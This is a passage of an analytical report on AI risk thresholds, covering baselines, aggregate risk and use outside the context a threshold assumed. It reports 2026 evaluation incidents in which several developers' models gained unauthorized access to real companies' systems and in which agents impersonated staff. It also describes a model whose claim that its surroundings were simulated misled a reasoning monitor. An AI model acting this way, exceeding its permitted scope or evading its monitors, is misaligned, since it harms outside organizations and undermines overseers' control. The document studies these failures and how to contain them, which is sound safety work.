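The choice of baseline matters even more. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Under the second baseline, each release can raise the starting point for the next. If every new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can reach 6.7 times its original level after 20 releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the Frontier Model Forum both raise concerns about this kind of "risk creep".

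Some developers use their competitors as the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks referred to this idea in some form. OpenAI's version allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to do so only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise meaningfully. It also promises to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that such clauses tie safety standards to industry practice rather than to an absolute level of risk.

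The reasoning behind these clauses works better for some contexts than for others. A criminal who can already use a rival's unprotected chatbot may gain little if a second company drops its protections. But accidents increase with the number of people who use a weakly protected system. Suppose two chatbots each have a million users, and one causes 1 serious accident a year while the other causes 10. If the safer company lowers its standards to match, the total rises from 11 accidents a year to 20.

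Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply the clauses reliably. A company would have to know that the rival's model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that the total risk won't rise. Developers often struggle to assess their own models, and they may not see all of a rival's protections. One careless company could also cause several others to lower their standards at once. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it should be allowed to be less safe because a competitor has caused more deaths.

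They also describe a safer comparison from European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. This makes good current practice the minimum standard, whereas a competitor clause can be used to excuse matching the weakest current practice.

Each developer's marginal risk can also be small when the total risk is enormous. Commenters on the forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* debated whether, with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only 3 to 10 times smaller than the total. One counterexample had three developers, each with an independent 80% chance. If that is the chance of causing the same catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2%. Without one of the developers it would still be 96%, so each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, about 1/31 of the total, and could call its contribution small.

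### Equal risk doesn't limit the total

The total risk can grow too large even if every deployment meets a fixed, absolute target. If 10,000 companies each use an agent with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a serious failure, the expected number of failures is one a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 63%.

To limit 10,000 deployments to a combined average of one failure per century, each would need a yearly risk of 1 in a million. If the number of deployments grew to 100,000, each would need a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million. A target strict enough for a small pilot can therefore become much too loose as a product spreads, even though no single deployment has become more dangerous.

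A risk target per deployment also depends on how a developer counts deployments. A company that splits one customer-service agent into ten regional agents could claim ten times the total risk allowance without changing what the agents do.

Rules for American rocket launches show how to keep the total allowed risk from growing when dangers are divided into more categories. Koessler and colleagues explain that the industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the same total.

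An AI developer could likewise set a yearly limit on the total risk from all deployments of a product, divide it among them, and reduce each share as the product spreads. It couldn't do the same for the whole industry, because it doesn't control how many systems its competitors deploy. Only a regulator or a binding agreement between developers could limit the industry's total risk.

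## What happens when a system is used outside the context its threshold assumed?

A threshold limits risk only in the context for which the developer calculated it, and a small amount of use elsewhere can cause most of the failures. If a system meets a target of 1 failure in 10,000 uses in its approved context but would fail once in 10 uses in another, moving just 1% of its use to the second context raises the average risk to about 11 times the target. Developers can also be mistaken about the context. In 2026, several leading developers found that their models had access to real systems during supposedly sealed tests.

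### Why AI contexts are hard to hold fixed

An AI system's context can change in an afternoon, while an office building in Memphis stays where it is, and converting it into a school takes months of work that inspectors can see. A company might connect its mail-sorting agent to the payment system, or an employee might share a log-in with a contractor. A customer might also *fine-tune* the model (train it further on new data) and accidentally weaken its refusals. Because one general model serves thousands of customers, many such changes can happen at once.

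Developers often describe a model's intended uses in a document called a model card or system card. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers have adopted these documents unevenly, and that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse a system. A developer may therefore set a threshold after carefully describing the expected users but without considering anyone else.

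The boundaries inside a product can also be unreliable. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), Meta's Muse agent took actions no one had asked for, which led employees to worry that it might be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. If it was, an agent permitted to handle one person's data was also handling someone else's.

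### How much stray use can a target bear?

Suppose 10,000 companies use the same agent, and 1% of them connect it to systems it was never meant to control.

| Context | Companies | Yearly risk for each | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 |
| Other | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 on average | 10.99 |

The 1% of companies outside the approved context account for 91% of the failures.

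To find how much stray use is acceptable, let s be its share of all use, R the risk in the approved context and W the risk in the other one. The average risk meets the target P* if:

> (1 − s)R + sW ≤ P*

When W is larger than R, solving for s gives the largest acceptable share:

> s = (P* − R)/(W − R)

If R equals P*, this share is zero. The uniform-risk rule permits the highest capability that meets the target, so if a developer deploys at that capability, any stray use in a riskier context pushes the overall risk above the target. If the developer instead halves the risk in the approved context to 0.5 in 10,000, the overall risk can stay within the target despite some stray use.

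| Risk in the other context | Largest share of stray use |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.05% |

Under the margin formula, halving the risk takes an extra 0.69 units of margin for the invented chatbot, 0.35 for the company agent and 0.17 for the security research tool. The table doesn't include the effect of a wider margin on the other context, where it would usually lower the risk too. Making the approved context safer achieves little, because even if its risk were zero, a target of 1 in 10,000 would be met only if no more than 0.1% of use were in a context that fails 1 time in 10.

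Shares this small are hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that stray use is below 0.05%, a developer would have to review about 6,000 randomly chosen uses and find none outside the approved context. If reviewers recognize only half of the stray uses, the developer would need a sample of about 12,000.

### The tests that were not sealed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic started to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems, which belonged to three organizations in total.

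Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment, because the outside testing company that supplied it, Irregular, had left an internet connection open without either company knowing. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. It had also left off the safeguards that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' underlying ability. "That is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained," the company writes. Leaving out the safeguards made sense for a sealed test with fictional targets, but a threshold for that test did not apply to unprotected models that could reach the internet.

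In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Other developers had the same problem. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that one of Meta's models entered another company's systems after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. *Another 'rogue' AI incident?* (Jha) describes a test in May in which Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies. Google said that Gemini mistook them for part of the test and stopped in all three cases.

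Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. It also reports that four developers, including OpenAI, disclosed incidents in tests Irregular oversaw. Such failures are much more likely to occur together when developers share a supplier.

The problem also arose in an evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents from that evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff. The agents did not access any private data.

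In Anthropic's first count, about one run in 23,500 gained unauthorized access to a real system, which would meet a target of 1 in 10,000 per run. Yet three organizations were breached, so a per-run target that seems strict can be too loose for a developer that runs tests on this scale. The rate was presumably higher among the runs that had an open connection.

Anthropic's later experiments suggest that risk can be high in the wrong context. In a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing to do so about 30% of the time. At a 30% rate, even a system with no risk in its approved context would exceed its threshold if more than 1 in 3,000 uses fell outside that context. The test was designed to provoke the behavior, and Anthropic is cautious about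 applying these rates to the real world. It also thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

In July the company considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It now thinks the models also reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, and pursued their task recklessly. But it still believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. In terms of the formula, the open connection created the stray use, and the models' behavior made W high.

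### What can keep a context in place?

*Identity checks* reduce stray use, but they establish who opened an account rather than who is using it. If a thief takes over one of 300 vetted accounts and uses it as much as its owner did, 0.33% of total use is stray. If the thief's use has a failure rate of 1 in 10, that is more than three times the stray use the target allows.

Intermediaries make users harder to identify, because a request can pass through several companies on its way to a model, and the model's developer may know only the reseller. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes an experiment in which HD Moore, a researcher at Dragos, sent nearly two million requests containing fake, traceable secrets to AI services. Some American hosts forwarded his requests to other organizations, including in China. Strangers also retrieved some of the fake credentials and tried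 to use them, in several cases within hours. The experiment shows one way outsiders could obtain a log-in to a vetted account, but it measured leaks, so it doesn't show how often outsiders get into such accounts.

*Limits on tools* are stronger in principle, since an agent with no connection to the payment system can't make a payment. But a limit can be missing without anyone noticing, as in the Irregular tests, or a capable model can get past it, as OpenAI's model did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model look for a way out under close human supervision.

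Anthropic also wants testers to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). This is sensible because the instruction still applies if someone sets up the environment wrongly, whereas the claim becomes false. But an instruction is a weaker barrier than having no internet connection. When Anthropic replayed parts of one incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often but did not always stop.

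Strict isolation also makes tests less realistic. Bloomberg reports that Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute think the best way to test some models' hacking abilities may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. In one of its own tests, the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. When tests allow such access, developers have to rely more on monitoring.

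Anthropic checked whether several kinds of monitoring would have caught its three main incidents.

| Protection | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that can block an action | Caught the behavior reliably |
| Cyber classifiers on the public model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers that check an agent's actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
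| New monitors that review the model's written reasoning afterwards | Would have missed one |

The last type of monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which misled the monitor. A monitor that checks actions and network traffic seems safer than one that relies on the model's own account.

Three incidents are too few to establish a catch rate. A monitor that catches three out of three could have a true rate as low as 37%. In the example with 1% stray use, the monitor would need to stop about 95% of the extra failures, even after the developer has halved the risk in the approved context. Demonstrating a 95% rate would take 59 catches in a row, on cases that resemble future ones.

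### Released weights

All these controls depend on the developer running the model or choosing who runs it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy without an account. The developer can't see the requests or disconnect a tool. Classifiers and monitors that ran alongside the model are absent unless the new operator installs them. The published model keeps the refusals that the developer trained into it, but users can train them out.

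The developer can then only estimate the share of stray use. Some control remains, because companies that host the model for others can still check their own customers, and people need expensive hardware to run a very large model. But the developer can't recall the copies if its estimate proves wrong, so before release it has to set the threshold for the contexts that people could plausibly create later, including those with better tools and no refusals.

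The Trump administration told developers that its planned voluntary testing regime would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. This seems backwards if the aim is to keep a system within the context its threshold assumed, because testing before release matters most when the developer can correct little after it.

### When should a developer recompute the threshold?

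A changed context can invalidate both the risk estimate and any statistical guarantee based on earlier tests. Four events should prompt a new calculation:

- *A new tool.* An agent that could only read invoices gains the power to pay them. The developer should keep the tool switched off until it has a risk estimate for the new combination.
- *A new user group.* A company opens its staff chatbot to customers, who may be more numerous and more hostile.
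- *An incident, including one at another company.* Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organizations it first managed to reach had not noticed anything, so waiting for a complaint could have taken much longer.
- *A shift in measured use.* If a review of 6,000 random uses finds three outside the approved context, the estimated share is 0.05%, and the true share could be as high as 0.13%. A developer whose limit is 0.05% should act then, because the limit may already be far behind.

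Anthropic's response to its incidents shows how the third trigger can work. It stopped all cyber evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts, and restarted them after adding protections. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. Anthropic's account includes a description of the new protections but no new estimate of the remaining risk. A developer would need that estimate to recompute a threshold.

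### Judging a model by its riskiest context

Because it is so hard to keep a general model within its assumed context, a critic could argue that developers should judge it by its riskiest plausible context. Outsiders would then have only one limit to check, and developers couldn't gain by describing a product's users too favorably. This rule would also have covered the unsealed tests, if somebody had thought to list them as a plausible context.

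The rule's drawback is that it treats rare uses as if they were the only ones. In the example, it would require the developer to cut the 1-in-10 risk in the other context to 1 in 10,000. If risk there rises with capability as steeply as it does for the invented agent, every customer would lose about 3.5 units of capability. Halving the risk in the approved context would meet the same target with a loss of 0.35 units, as long as less than 0.05% of use falls outside that context. A developer judged as though its controls didn't exist would also have less reason to improve them.

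This reply works only if the developer can show that stray use is rare enough. If the target is 1 in a million and the failure rate in the wrong context is 1 in 10, fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses can be stray. To verify that, the developer would have to review about 300,000 uses and find no stray ones. It is therefore better to set the threshold for the riskiest plausible context when the harms are the most severe, or when the developer publishes the model's weights.

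For other uses, a regulator could require developers to assume a minimum share of stray use, such as 1%, unless they have evidence that the true share is lower. If the approved context already takes up half the target, the agent could then fail at most about 1 time in 200 in the other context.
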